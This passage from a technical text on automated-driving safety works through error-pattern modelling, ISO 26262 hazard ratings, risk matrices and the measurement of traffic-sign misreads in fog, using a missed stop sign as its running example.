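The ISO model does not specify how many errors cause a hazard, or in what order they must occur. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) adds this by describing errors as sequences over time. A hazardous error pattern is a rule that identifies the dangerous sequences, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". Their method for finding such rules, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour.

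Their case study is an automated speed control that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Normally the car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², and stops 5 m behind the vehicle after 15 s. At each moment the control works out the braking it needs:

a = v² / (2(d − 5))

Here v is the car's speed in m/s and d is its distance from the vehicle in metres. If something interrupts the braking, v stays high while d shrinks, so the car has to brake harder afterwards, which can make up for a short interruption. A collision becomes unavoidable once stopping within d would require more than 8 m/s², the car's maximum deceleration.

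Czarnecki and Kuwajima first calculated which interruptions cause a crash. They pessimistically assumed that the car accelerates whenever it is not braking and is below its top speed. The shortest interruption that can cause contact lasts 1.97 s. One long interruption at the worst moment does more damage than several short ones. In their example, a single interruption of 2.39 s leads to an impact at 6 m/s, as do two interruptions totaling 4 s.

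Czarnecki and Kuwajima then worked back through the software. The controller stops braking whenever the tracker reports nothing ahead, so braking is interrupted exactly when the tracker has lost the vehicle. With time steps of 0.1 s, a crash requires the tracker to have lost the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 steps. The tracker gets its input from the detector, a neural network. The tracker keeps tracking an object through a few missed frames, so it can remove errors but never adds any. Working out exactly which misses get through is difficult, so the researchers cautiously treat any approach with 19 or more missed detections as potentially hazardous.

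The reasoning stops at the neural network, because nobody can trace its errors back to properties of the image in the same way. The resulting requirement, which testers can check, limits how often the network misses the vehicle in 19 or more of the 150 frames in an approach. An approach with 18 misses, an error rate of 12%, cannot end in a crash in this model.

To check the method, Czarnecki and Kuwajima ran a complete driving system with a lidar-based detector in a detailed simulator. The model, with its settings matched to the simulated car, predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The model's limit was conservative, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the interruptions than the model assumed.

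These figures do not apply to a camera reading signs, and the most dangerous pattern of errors can also differ. In the fog, the car takes about 38 frames between 100 m, where the sign first becomes detectable, and 72 m, the last point from which it can stop. Suppose the tracker accepts a sign only after ten matching frames in a row. If the classifier misses the first 28 frames and gets the rest right, the car stops at the line. If it instead misses every tenth frame, making only 13 errors over the whole approach, the tracker never gets ten in a row and the car does not brake. In the speed-control study, an unbroken run of errors was the worst case because that tracker bridges short gaps. A change to the tracker can therefore create a hazard even if the classifier's error rate stays the same.

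Czarnecki and Kuwajima also modelled a car that fails to yield at a junction with a stop sign, though they give no figures for it. Besides the total number of time steps with hazardous behaviour, they identified the number of such steps in a row and the number in a row at the start of a scenario as useful measures. Their backwards reasoning needs software with separate parts whose outputs people can interpret. It would not work on a car that runs mainly on neural networks from the camera to the steering, because there may be no sign output to examine.

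### The analyst decides what the pathway contains

The analyst chooses where a harm pathway starts, which events count and where it stops. The pathway in the example starts with fog. If it started earlier, with the manager who approved the control for use in fog, the obvious remedy would be to withdraw the approval instead of buying a better camera. The pathway ends with the other driver's broken ribs, but it could continue to a third car that hits the wreckage. The analyst also has to decide whether to count a driver who swerves into a ditch without touching either car.

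Any analysis has to make such choices. They matter most when someone adds up the risk, because omitting a pathway has the same effect on the total as setting its probability to zero.

An analyst who lists only the ways in which the car can fail to stop will miss the injuries it can cause by stopping unnecessarily. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 30 m apart, on a straight road with no junction, in fog with a visibility of 100 m. The classifier in the first car mistakes a red advertising board for a stop sign, and the car brakes at 5 m/s². The driver behind takes 2 s to react and then brakes equally hard. The cars collide 4 s after the first one began to brake, with the second going 36 km/h faster. If the driver had reacted in 1 s, the second car would have stopped with about 8 m to spare. A driver who arrives later at the same speed and finds a car standing in the road needs 94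 m to stop, assuming the same 2 s reaction and braking, which is only just within the 100 m visibility.

An analysis of missed signs would leave out injuries caused by needless stops, even if all its numbers were correct. These injuries may also have more opportunities to happen, because a car can stop needlessly on any stretch of road but can miss a stop sign only where there is one.

Needless braking is a well-known hazard. Graubohm and colleagues cite an example from ISO 21448 in which an automatic emergency brake misclassifies a traffic sign and brakes for it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima include hard braking in their table of hazards but leave it out of their worked fault tree "for simplicity". Because they state the omission, a reader can put the pathway back, whereas an unrecorded omission is much harder to find.

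Other pathways are harder to foresee. After three needless stops in a week, a driver may switch the control off and later run through a real stop sign without its help. The classifier may also read a stop sign correctly and the car stop at the line, only for a following driver who never saw the sign to hit the car from behind. An analyst applying guide words to the classifier's errors would miss this second pathway, because the classifier made no error.

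Czarnecki and Kuwajima set aside part of the acceptable risk for such cases:

λ(overlooked) + λ₁ + λ₂ + … ≤ λ(total)

λ(total) is the highest crash rate the analyst will accept, λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the limits for each listed situation, and λ(overlooked) is an allowance for dangerous situations that nobody listed. They suggest estimating the allowance with the help of established catalogues of driving scenarios. A catalogue can expose what one team forgot, but it is no help with situations that its compilers forgot as well.

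Analysts disagree about whether a list can ever be complete. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, argue that completeness is possible in theory if analysts derive scenarios from a model of how the car and its surroundings interact, instead of starting with a ready-made list. They identified 13 hazards for a motorway system this way, but did not show that there were no others. The scenarios will also miss anything that people leave out when they write the model of the surroundings. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone would find all the unknown dangerous scenarios, which seems the safer assumption.

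### Looking for conditions nobody has listed

Records of past crashes are one source of ideas. Becker and colleagues drew on the categories in a US database of fatal crashes, along with other lists, to compile 210 variables that could prompt an analyst. The entries on erratic driving led them to a new triggering event. If lane markings are missing, a car may steer by following the vehicle in front, and that vehicle may be swerving. But crash records mostly reflect what goes wrong for human drivers, so they are unlikely to include a sticker that makes a sign unreadable only to a neural network.

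Simulation is another way to find hazardous scenarios. In *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues propose starting from a known hazardous scenario and varying its parameters. For the stop sign, these could be visibility, the sun's height and the sign's angle. They give no results for the proposal, and a simulator can vary only the conditions its programmers thought to include.

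Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, searched recorded drives for objects that the system had missed for reasons not on their existing list. The recordings came from a car with four lidars on its roof, driven mostly on European motorways. Experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which conditions affect which others. In their network, the chance of missing an object depended on whether something blocked the view of it, whether part of it was outside the field of view, and whether there were reflections.

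The software learned the probabilities for this network from 80% of the data. For each object in the other 20%, it calculated a p-value, the share of the training data with an outcome at least as improbable. It flagged a scene if more than 5% of the objects had p-values of 5% or below. On average, it flagged under 4% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine one by one. The experts saw a possible new explanation in 33 of the 62 scenes they examined for missed objects.

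The team then added some of the new explanations to the network and ran the test again. If a condition matters, including it should make fewer scenes look improbable.

| Condition added | Error or condition it might affect | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Missed objects | −25% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Blocked view | −50% | Accepted |
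| Traffic density | Reflections | +8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or town | Missed objects | −4% | Inconclusive |
| Whether the other vehicle was parked, stopped or moving | Missed objects | +29% | Rejected |

The comparison between motorways and towns was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from towns. The experts' first diagram had left out dense traffic, an unsurprising reason for a lidar to miss a car. Testing was limited to conditions with labelled data, so other ideas, such as cars loaded on a trailer, remained untested. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still be incomplete after many rounds.

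The same procedure could work for the sign classifier, with the software flagging approaches to signs instead of lidar objects. The flagged approaches might involve signs covered in dew, for example, which can form on foggy nights and dull a reflective surface. But the recordings have to include foggy approaches, or the software will have none to flag.

Analysts can also ask a language model for a second list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reproduces one by DeepSeek-V3 that includes unintended braking leading to rear-end collisions, alongside business losses such as fines and warranty claims. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on industrial hazard analyses of one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. With worked examples to follow, all nine scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best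 score for the chain of events leading to the hazard was only 0.2, and a common fault was leaving out important details of the situation. Newer models may do better. The test also gave the models the hazard, so it did not measure whether they could find one that the engineers had missed. An analyst can check this by writing a list before seeing the model's and then comparing the two.

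## Rating severity, exposure and the driver's ability to prevent harm

After listing the hazards, the team has to decide how strictly to engineer against each one. Carmakers usually do this with the rating procedure in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. An analyst gives every hazardous event a class for severity, exposure and controllability, and the three classes together determine how rigorous the development has to be. The procedure needs no test data, so a team can use it before the car is built. But the result depends a good deal on how the analyst describes the situation and what they assume about the driver.

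### Three scales and a sum

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the classes for severity and controllability. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces ISO's examples for exposure.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
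| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Once a month or more for an average driver | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

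A high controllability number is bad news, because it means that people are unlikely to prevent the harm.

ISO 26262 uses a lookup table to convert the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. If the sum is 6 or less, or any of the numbers is zero, the event gets no level and the carmaker's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Level C should not be confused with controllability classes such as "C2".

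Abbaspour and colleagues give some typical results. An airbag that goes off for no reason is level D, some kinds of unintended braking are C, failed brake lights are B, and losing the rear lights on both sides is A.

*Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) explains that the level first expresses how risky a hazardous event is, and later determines which design and testing methods engineers should use. A safety goal, such as "the car must not enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping", links the two uses by taking on the level of the event it is meant to prevent. If several events lead to the same goal, the goal takes the highest of their levels.

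Krisper notes that the scales are logarithmic, so adding class numbers amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The steps are uneven, though. One point is added both for going from three times a year to once a month, which multiplies the exposure by four, and for going from once a month to once a day, which multiplies it by thirty.

### The missed stop sign in four uses

For the situation "approaching a stop sign at a rural junction", in any weather, the severity is S3 because a car that hits the side of another at 80 km/h can easily kill. The crash in the running example only broke the other driver's ribs, but the analyst rates the harm such a collision could do. Becker and colleagues took a similar approach for their motorway system. They filtered US crash records from 2015 by road type and by what happened just before the crash, and used the worst outcomes as a crude guide to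 severity.

Exposure is E4 if most drives include a stop sign. Controllability depends on what the car does with the classifier's output. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Use of the classifier | What the driver does when it misses the sign | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard display | Brakes as usual | C0 | (zero rule) | None |
| Warning | Usually brakes, but may have been waiting for the warning | C1 | 8 | B |
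| Supervised control, attentive driver | Notices that the car is not slowing, and brakes | C2 | 9 | C |
| Supervised control, driver who relies on it | Notices too late | C3 | 10 | D |
| Driverless car | There is no driver | C3 | 10 | D |

Severity and exposure stay the same throughout, because how the output is used changes neither the force of the collision nor the number of stop signs on the road. The choice between C0 and C1 matters most. If the analyst chooses C0 because drivers never come to depend on the warning, the zero rule applies and the hazard gets no level instead of B.

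Controllability also covers people other than the driver. ISO's definition, which *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* quotes, refers to the timely reactions of "the persons involved". A crossing driver who sees the car coming and stops has controlled the event. When the car stops needlessly on the open road, control depends mostly on the driver behind. An analyst might rate that hazard S2, E4 and C2, which add up to 8 and give level B, so the level required for needless stops can be as high as for a missed warning.

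### How the wording of the situation changes the level

"Approaching a stop sign" happens on almost every drive, so with a driver who relies on the control, it is rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. For the same car, sign and collision, "approaching a stop sign in fog" is rated S3, E2 and C3, a sum of 8, which gives level B, because it happens to most drivers a few times a year.

Published analyses differ on how much to lower the exposure rating for bad weather. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues rate heavy fog E2. Wu and colleagues tested language models on industrial hazard analyses and compared the models with a simple set of rules that lowers exposure by one class for bad weather or low visibility. For the stop sign, that rule gives E3 and level C. These differences affect development costs because, according to Krisper, a drop from D to C can halve the development effort.

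The right wording depends on the cause of the hazard. If a software fault can make the control ignore a stop sign in any weather, the broad wording is correct. If the classifier misses signs only in fog, the narrow wording better describes when the hazard can occur. The broad wording is also flawed because it combines the exposure of all weathers with a controllability class that is most convincing in fog. Someone who trusts an attentive driver to catch a missed sign in sunshine would rate clear weather C2 and arrive at level C.

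Becker and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the situation only in terms of lasting features, such as the type of road and lane, and bringing in weather later as a triggering condition. This seems better for the sign classifier because it makes it harder to count the rarity of fog twice. Suppose 1% of approaches are foggy and the classifier misses 20% of signs in fog and none otherwise. Its miss rate over all approaches is 0.2%. An analyst who then multiplies that figure by 1% to account for the rarity of fog gets 0.002%, which is a hundred times too low.

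Adding more detail to the situation lowers the level further. "Approaching a stop sign in fog at dusk with a cyclist crossing from the left" may happen to most drivers less than once a year, which makes it E1 and level A. A safety goal takes the highest level among its events without adding them together, so an analyst can make a hazard look minor by dividing it into enough narrow situations. Fog, low sun, heavy rain and snow on the sign might each occur a few times a year and each get level B, but together they occur at least monthly, which makes level C. A reviewer can catch this by also rating the undivided situation and asking for an explanation of any difference.

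Some situations are so rare that the procedure stops being useful. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) deals with last-moment manoeuvres to avoid or soften a crash. The scenarios could be catastrophic, but exposure to them was so low that the researchers could not use integrity levels to determine their safety goal.

ISO also allows analysts to rate exposure by either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up, and Krisper warns that switching between them can change the class entirely. On a half-hour drive with two stop signs, a car approaching at 80 km/h spends about nine seconds in total within the last 100 m before a sign. This happens on every drive but takes up only 0.5% of driving time, so it seems much rarer when rated by duration. Frequency suits the missed stop sign because each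 approach is one opportunity to fail, while duration suits the needless stop, which can happen at any moment on the open road.

Wishful thinking can influence these ratings. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) points out that ISO 26262 provides no truly objective rating method and relies on experts' skills, while the cost of meeting the higher levels always pushes the industry towards lower ones. The German car industry association, the VDA, publishes a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes, which at least gives companies a common starting point.

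Wu and colleagues had two safety engineers independently review each of 3,000 industrial cases. The two agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. However, the reviewers had trained together on the rules, and each case came with its situation already described, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well two teams would agree if each had to divide up the situations itself.

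### Exposure is not the failure rate

ISO defines exposure as being in a situation that can be hazardous if the failure happens at the same time. The analyst assumes the failure has occurred and asks how often the car would be in such a situation. The rating leaves out how often the failure itself occurs, which nobody knows at this stage.

Exposure, meaning how often the car is in a given driving situation, is easy to confuse with how often the system malfunctions. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) reports that some hazards of a cruise control were rated level C, mostly because cars spend so much time on motorways and city roads. It argues that the malfunction would be rare and recommends taking that into account to avoid unnecessarily high ratings. But the level determines how much work the team must do to make the malfunction rare. If a team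 lowers the level because it expects few malfunctions, it also drops some of the work that would have justified that expectation.

The terms are also used inconsistently. Abbaspour and colleagues use "occurrence" as another name for exposure. Diagrams in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, show occurrence as a fourth factor alongside severity, exposure and controllability. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* found no definition of it in either standard. Readers of someone else's risk assessment should therefore check whether "E2" refers to the fog or to the missed sign.

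### Why ISO 21448 keeps the hazards and drops the levels

For hazards without a fault, analysts can reuse the list of hazardous events from the ISO 26262 analysis, but they assign no integrity levels. Instead, they apply a simpler test, described by Becker and colleagues, and continue the analysis if an event has a severity above S0 and a controllability above C0. The test does not include exposure, so analysts cannot exclude a stop sign in fog just because fog is rare.

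This analysis leaves out the levels because, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) argues, ISO 26262 uses one letter for both how much the risk has to come down and how dependable the measures that reduce it have to be. Stricter development methods make those measures more dependable by reducing the chance of a programming mistake or an undetected hardware failure, which is what a standard for malfunctions needs. But even a classifier developed to level D, the strictest, can still fail to read a sign that keeps 12% of its contrast.

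A low level can be just as misleading, which is the main argument of Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm. In their experience, people treat AI perception parts rated QM as harmless and exclude them from further safety analysis. Their example is a feature for hands-free driving on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car then leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and therefore gives QM. Since severity and controllability are both above zero, ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the residual risk.

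Abbaspour and colleagues assume, for the sake of the example, that this risk is unacceptable. They have no measurements, so they don't establish how often QM parts are dangerous in practice, but the arithmetic is enough to show that a QM rating can hide a common problem. An event rated S1 and C1 adds up to at most 6, so it stays at QM even if it slightly injures someone on every drive. A sign classifier that began as a dashboard display would also be rated QM, and a carmaker that later connects it to the brakes could easily keep the old rating.

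### Can the driver prevent it?

Controllability is the hardest of the three to rate. Becker and colleagues found that crash records are little help. According to Monkhouse, experts usually rate controllability by combining their knowledge of the feature with their experience of how cars handle.

Rating the driver's ability to prevent harm worked reasonably well for older cars. Monkhouse traces the idea to European research projects of the early 1990s, which sorted hazards into five classes of controllability. A follow-up project, CAST, simulated some of the hazards, and the results correlated with ratings that experts had made at their desks. For some failures, engineers can set a measurable limit. In Monkhouse's example, an engine control must not exceed the acceleration the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. A driver pressing the pedal notices the surge and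 lifts their foot.

Those ratings were based on the assumption that the driver was driving. A driver using a speed and stop control supervises it instead, and Monkhouse draws on two classic papers to explain why people supervise automation badly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves. Parasuraman and Riley added in 1997 that users may rely on automation too much, or use it where it doesn't work well. Monkhouse's example of such misuse is using adaptive cruise control in fog.

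These arguments come from theory and other industries and don't include a figure for how many drivers would catch a missed stop sign, but the timing can be calculated. In Monkhouse's model of human control, a person must understand an event, choose a response and carry it out within the time available. In the fog, a driver who acts as soon as the sign appears at 100 m has just enough room to stop, even with a 2 s reaction time. But a supervising driver has reason to wait, because the car normally brakes by itself.

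If the control had recognised the sign at the last useful moment, it would have started to brake about 50 m from the line. The driver can't tell that something is wrong until the car passes that point without braking. Even if they react within 1 s and brake as hard as the control would have, they cross the line at 53 km/h. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² reduces the crossing speed to about 25 km/h, which is still too fast to avoid entering the junction.

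The driver may do worse than that, because the fog also hides the sign from them, and a driver who has not seen it has no reason to expect the car to brake. A careful driver may still recognise the junction from road markings or memory. The crossing driver's view is just as poor, so they are no more reliable as a safeguard. C3 therefore seems right for a foggy approach, even if an analyst would choose C2 in sunshine.

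An alert would help only if the car detected that it had missed something. Becker and colleagues cite estimates that a driver needs 10 to 15 s to take over from a motorway system after an alert. At 80 km/h the car travels 222 m in 10 s, more than twice the visibility. Those estimates are for drivers who are allowed to look away from the road, so a supervising driver should be quicker.

Language models are not yet a substitute for the experts here. Wu and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and those models did worst at rating controllability. The best model scored 0.216 out of 1 for controllability on a measure that gives each class equal weight, compared with 0.514 for severity. The models were more lenient when asked to write out their reasoning first, and the share of events with a real integrity level that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

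### A risk score for traffic signs

Carlton and Eshete rate the risks of traffic-sign recognition differently. Their profile, a thesis from December 2023, applies the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to cars at automation level 3 and above. NIST hosts the profile on its website, but it is not a NIST standard.

The profile gives each risk an impact score from 1 (minor) to 3 (major, including possible loss of life) and a likelihood score from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (certain), and adds the two scores. A total of 2 or 3 is low, 4 is moderate, 5 is high, and 6 or 7 is critical. Risks that score 5 or more require a response plan.

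| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree or other object blocks the sign | Likely (3) | Major (3) | 6, critical |
| Users depend on the system and miss its failures | Possible (2) | Major (3) | 5, high |
| The system misreads a sign because of vandalism, ageing or environmental conditions | Unlikely (1) | Major (3) | 4, moderate |
| The system reports a sign that is not there | Unlikely (1) | Major (3) | 4, moderate |

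Fog belongs in the third row. The profile recommends that companies "watch" this risk, whose score is one point below the level that requires a plan. Yet Carlton and Eshete offer no measured rate to support "unlikely", and they don't specify whether it applies to each approach, each car or the whole fleet. Suppose 100,000 cars each make 20 foggy approaches to stop signs a year, and the classifier misses one sign in 1,000. Most people would call a miss on any one approach unlikely, but there would be 2,000 misses a year across the fleet.

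The scale adds to the problem because impact stops at 3, so an unlikely risk can never score more than 4, however many people it could kill. A minor nuisance that is certain to occur scores 5 and gets a plan. This fits badly with the profile's statement that risk tolerance should be low because a malfunction in sign recognition could be so dangerous.

The profile also has separate scores for misreading and over-reliance. In a supervised car, the collision happens only if both occur, and fog makes both more likely at the same time. To address over-reliance, Carlton and Eshete suggest adding map data, which would help in fog, and alerting the driver when the system detects an error, which would not.

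Carlton and Eshete present their list as a starting point. They tell companies to average the judgements of several experts, use data from tests and real use, and review the scores regularly. A company that measured its classifier in fog and changed "unlikely" to "possible" would reach a score of 5 and have to write a plan. The danger is that a company copies the 1 from the list without measuring anything.

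### What coarse scores are good for

Risk matrices, tables that combine a likelihood class with a severity class, have had severe critics for years. Krisper lists 24 problems with them, building on work by the risk analyst Tony Cox. One example from that work uses a matrix from a US military standard to compare two fuel leaks. The first leak spills one ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the matrix ranks the second higher because each spill is larger, even though the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

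Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent events are mild and rare events are severe. The sign classifier's errors have this pattern. Needless braking is probably frequent and mostly harmless, while missed stop signs are rarer and sometimes fatal. An engineer can reduce missed signs by letting the classifier report a sign on less evidence, but this causes more needless braking. A matrix with three or four classes is too coarse to show which setting injures fewer people.

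Krisper concludes that analysts should abandon matrices and work with numerical ranges and probability distributions. His research group develops a tool for doing so, which may bias his conclusion but doesn't affect the fuel example. He also accepts that a quantitative analysis can overlook a risk as easily as a matrix can.

Defenders of risk matrices usually say that they are for ranking risks and that nobody should read the scores as measurements. Matrices are simple, people from different departments can discuss them, and they work with little or no data, which is normal at the start of a project. A team with forty hazards and no test results can begin with a matrix, and inventing precise probabilities would be no better.

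This defence is reasonable for risks that differ greatly, such as a missed stop sign and a flickering dashboard symbol. A matrix is unreliable for risks that are close together, as the two leaks show, and the defence does not cover using a score as a cut-off. If a company makes no plan for fog because the risk scores 4, its decision depends on the word "unlikely". Replacing that word with a number requires counting how often the classifier misreads signs in fog.

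## Measuring how often signs are misread in fog

Before replacing "unlikely" with a number, the analyst has to define what to measure. For the missed stop sign, it is the probability per approach, in fog of a stated visibility, that the system has made a hazardous error by the time the car has to act. A car at 80 km/h needs 72 m to stop, so an approach counts as an error if the system has not confirmed the stop sign by the time the car is 72 m from the line.

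error rate at visibility V = approaches with a hazardous error by the deadline ÷ all approaches at visibility V

Suppose engineers drive 500 approaches in fog with a visibility of about 100 m. The system confirms the sign in time on 470 of them, confirms it too late on 28, and never confirms it on 2. The hazardous error rate is 30 in 500, or 6%. If the engineers counted only the signs that the system never confirmed, they would report 0.4%.

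The rate applies only to one speed and one visibility. At 50 km/h the car can stop in 33 m, and at that distance the sign keeps 37% of its contrast in the same fog, compared with 12% at 72 m. The engineers would probably find far fewer late readings at 50 km/h with the same classifier.

Needless stops need a separate count, per hour or per kilometre of foggy driving, because the system can report a phantom sign where there is no sign to approach. Both counts have to come from the same settings, because lowering a detector's threshold, the confidence score above which it reports a sign, reduces misses but adds phantom signs. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover missed objects with a stated increase in false alarms. It notes that most research on bad weather reports average precision, which summarises performance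 over all thresholds. Average precision doesn't give the miss rate at the one threshold a car runs at.

### Why overall accuracy answers a different question

Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, usually with images from all weather conditions mixed together. Suppose 1% of the images are foggy, and the classifier gets 98% of the clear ones right and 60% of the foggy ones. Its accuracy is 97.6%. If it got only 30% of the foggy images right, its accuracy would still be 97.3%.

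Counting images also doesn't show whether the classifier meets the deadline. The camera takes 135 frames in the last 100 m, about 97 of them after the car has passed the 72 m point. A classifier that misread the first 38 frames of every approach and read the rest correctly would score 72%, but the car would never stop at the line.

Accuracy also treats all confusions alike. Suppose two versions of the classifier each make 20 errors in 1,000 foggy approaches. Version A reads a limit of 70 as 80 on 18 approaches and misses a stop sign on 2. Version B misreads the limit on 8 and misses a stop sign on 12. Both are 98% accurate. If the analyst judges a missed stop sign to be 50 times as bad as the misread limit, the weighted totals are 118 for version A and 608 for version B. The factor of 50 is a judgement, so the analyst should also publish the unweighted counts for each hazard so that readers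 can apply their own weights.

Current vision models have high overall accuracy on traffic signs. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.27 million images of 454 kinds of sign and compared 19 models. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, did best in the main comparison, with 95.3% accuracy. On images less than 30 pixels across, it scored 93.1%, while ResNet50, an older standard network, fell from 92.6% to 87.7%. The small images matter for the car in the fog because its stop sign is about 25 pixels wide at 72 m, even through a narrow 30° lens. When every kind of sign counted equally, however rare, CLIP's average accuracy was only 90.8%, and 85.8% on the small images. The collection includes foggy photographs, but Zhao and colleagues give no separate result for them.

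### Signs that the detector never finds

Every image in that comparison is a crop, cut from a larger picture by someone who had already found the sign. A test on crops therefore cannot show when the detector misses a sign, which may be the most common failure in fog.

*Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) shows why a threshold that engineers choose in clear weather may be wrong in fog. The researchers ran a detector on whole street scenes from Belgium. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 25% of the signs in the original images, 50% after software had added rain, and 60% after it had added fog. To get the miss rate in fog down to 25%, they would have had to accept every candidate the detector proposed, however weak. Detectors have improved a lot since then, and the researchers did not state a visibility for their fog, so the 60% is only of historical interest.

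Test sets can also lose the hardest images before anyone runs a detector on them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an Indian collection of night-time sign images whose compilers discarded frames with severe glare or motion blur. A car's camera records such frames too, so the researchers went back to the original videos and tested their system on every frame. Engineers who record approaches to signs in fog should also test on every frame, and keep the recordings in which even a person can't find the sign.

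### Ten looks at the same sign

A car's camera captures each sign many times, so a classifier's error rate on single images may overstate how often the car misreads a sign. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the repeated views help.

The team started with 1,307 series of photographs from a well-known German collection. Each series shows one physical sign in 29 or 30 cropped images as a car approaches it. They used 522 series to train the classifier, a conventional neural network, and set aside 392 for calibration and 392 for testing.

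The photographs had no record of the weather, so the researchers used software to add nine kinds of defect: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. To combine these realistically, they generated 2.7 million situations from German weather records and street locations on OpenStreetMap. They made 28 copies of each calibration and test series and gave each copy a random situation. Haze stayed the same throughout a series, while motion blur could vary between images. They then cut each copy to ten images, starting at a random point.

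The classifier mislabelled 7.89% of these images when it classified each one separately. The researchers then added majority voting, in which the system chooses the most frequent label so far and breaks ties in favour of the latest image. Voting reduced the error rate to an average of 5.57% over the ten steps, and to 3.69% at the tenth. The rate was still falling at that point, so a longer series would probably have reduced it further.

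These figures combine all conditions, and all the defects were simulated. Groß and colleagues expect the gain from voting to carry over to real images, because their alterations are realistic and other researchers have reported similar gains, but they did not test this. Some of the improvement also comes from the sign growing as the car approaches, which makes later images easier to read even on their own. The series start at random points, so the tenth image could be at almost any distance from the sign. An analyst therefore cannot use 3.69% as the rate of missed stop signs in fog, where the car has a fixed deadline and the detector may not find the sign at all.

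### Frames that fail together

The same figures show that treating frames as independent can greatly understate the vote's error rate. Suppose each of ten images had a 7.89% chance of being wrong, regardless of the others. The vote could be wrong only if at least five images were wrong, which would happen in about 0.06% of series. The vote's actual error rate at the tenth image was more than 60 times as high.

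The main reason for counting errors by approach is that whatever spoils one image usually spoils the next. Fog that hides the sign in one frame is still there a thirtieth of a second later, as are any faded paint and dirt on the lens. In the running example, the camera takes 38 frames on each approach between 100 m and 72 m, but a thousand approaches are much closer to a thousand independent trials than to 38,000.

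### An error bound for each situation

Groß and colleagues also wanted the system to estimate, at each moment, how likely its current answer was to be wrong. They used an uncertainty wrapper, a separate piece of software that treats the classifier as a sealed box. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

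1. Engineers list the factors that could make the classifier fail, such as rain or a dirty lens, and choose a way to measure each one.
2. Software builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about those factors, which sorts situations into groups with similar error rates.
3. Engineers run the classifier on calibration images that played no part in building the tree and that represent the conditions of use. They count the errors in each group.
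4. For each group, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence. The bound is higher than the rate they observed, to allow for luck.
5. On the road, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching group and outputs its bound along with the classifier's label.

In the sign study, the tree was at most eight questions deep, every group had at least 200 calibration samples, and the confidence level was 99.9%. The researchers gave the wrapper extra information about the series so far, including how many classifications agreed with the vote and how certain those classifications were. The lowest bound was then 0.72%, and it applied to 65.9% of cases (a case is one moment in a series). A wrapper that used only single images had a lowest bound more than twice as high, which applied to only about half as many cases.

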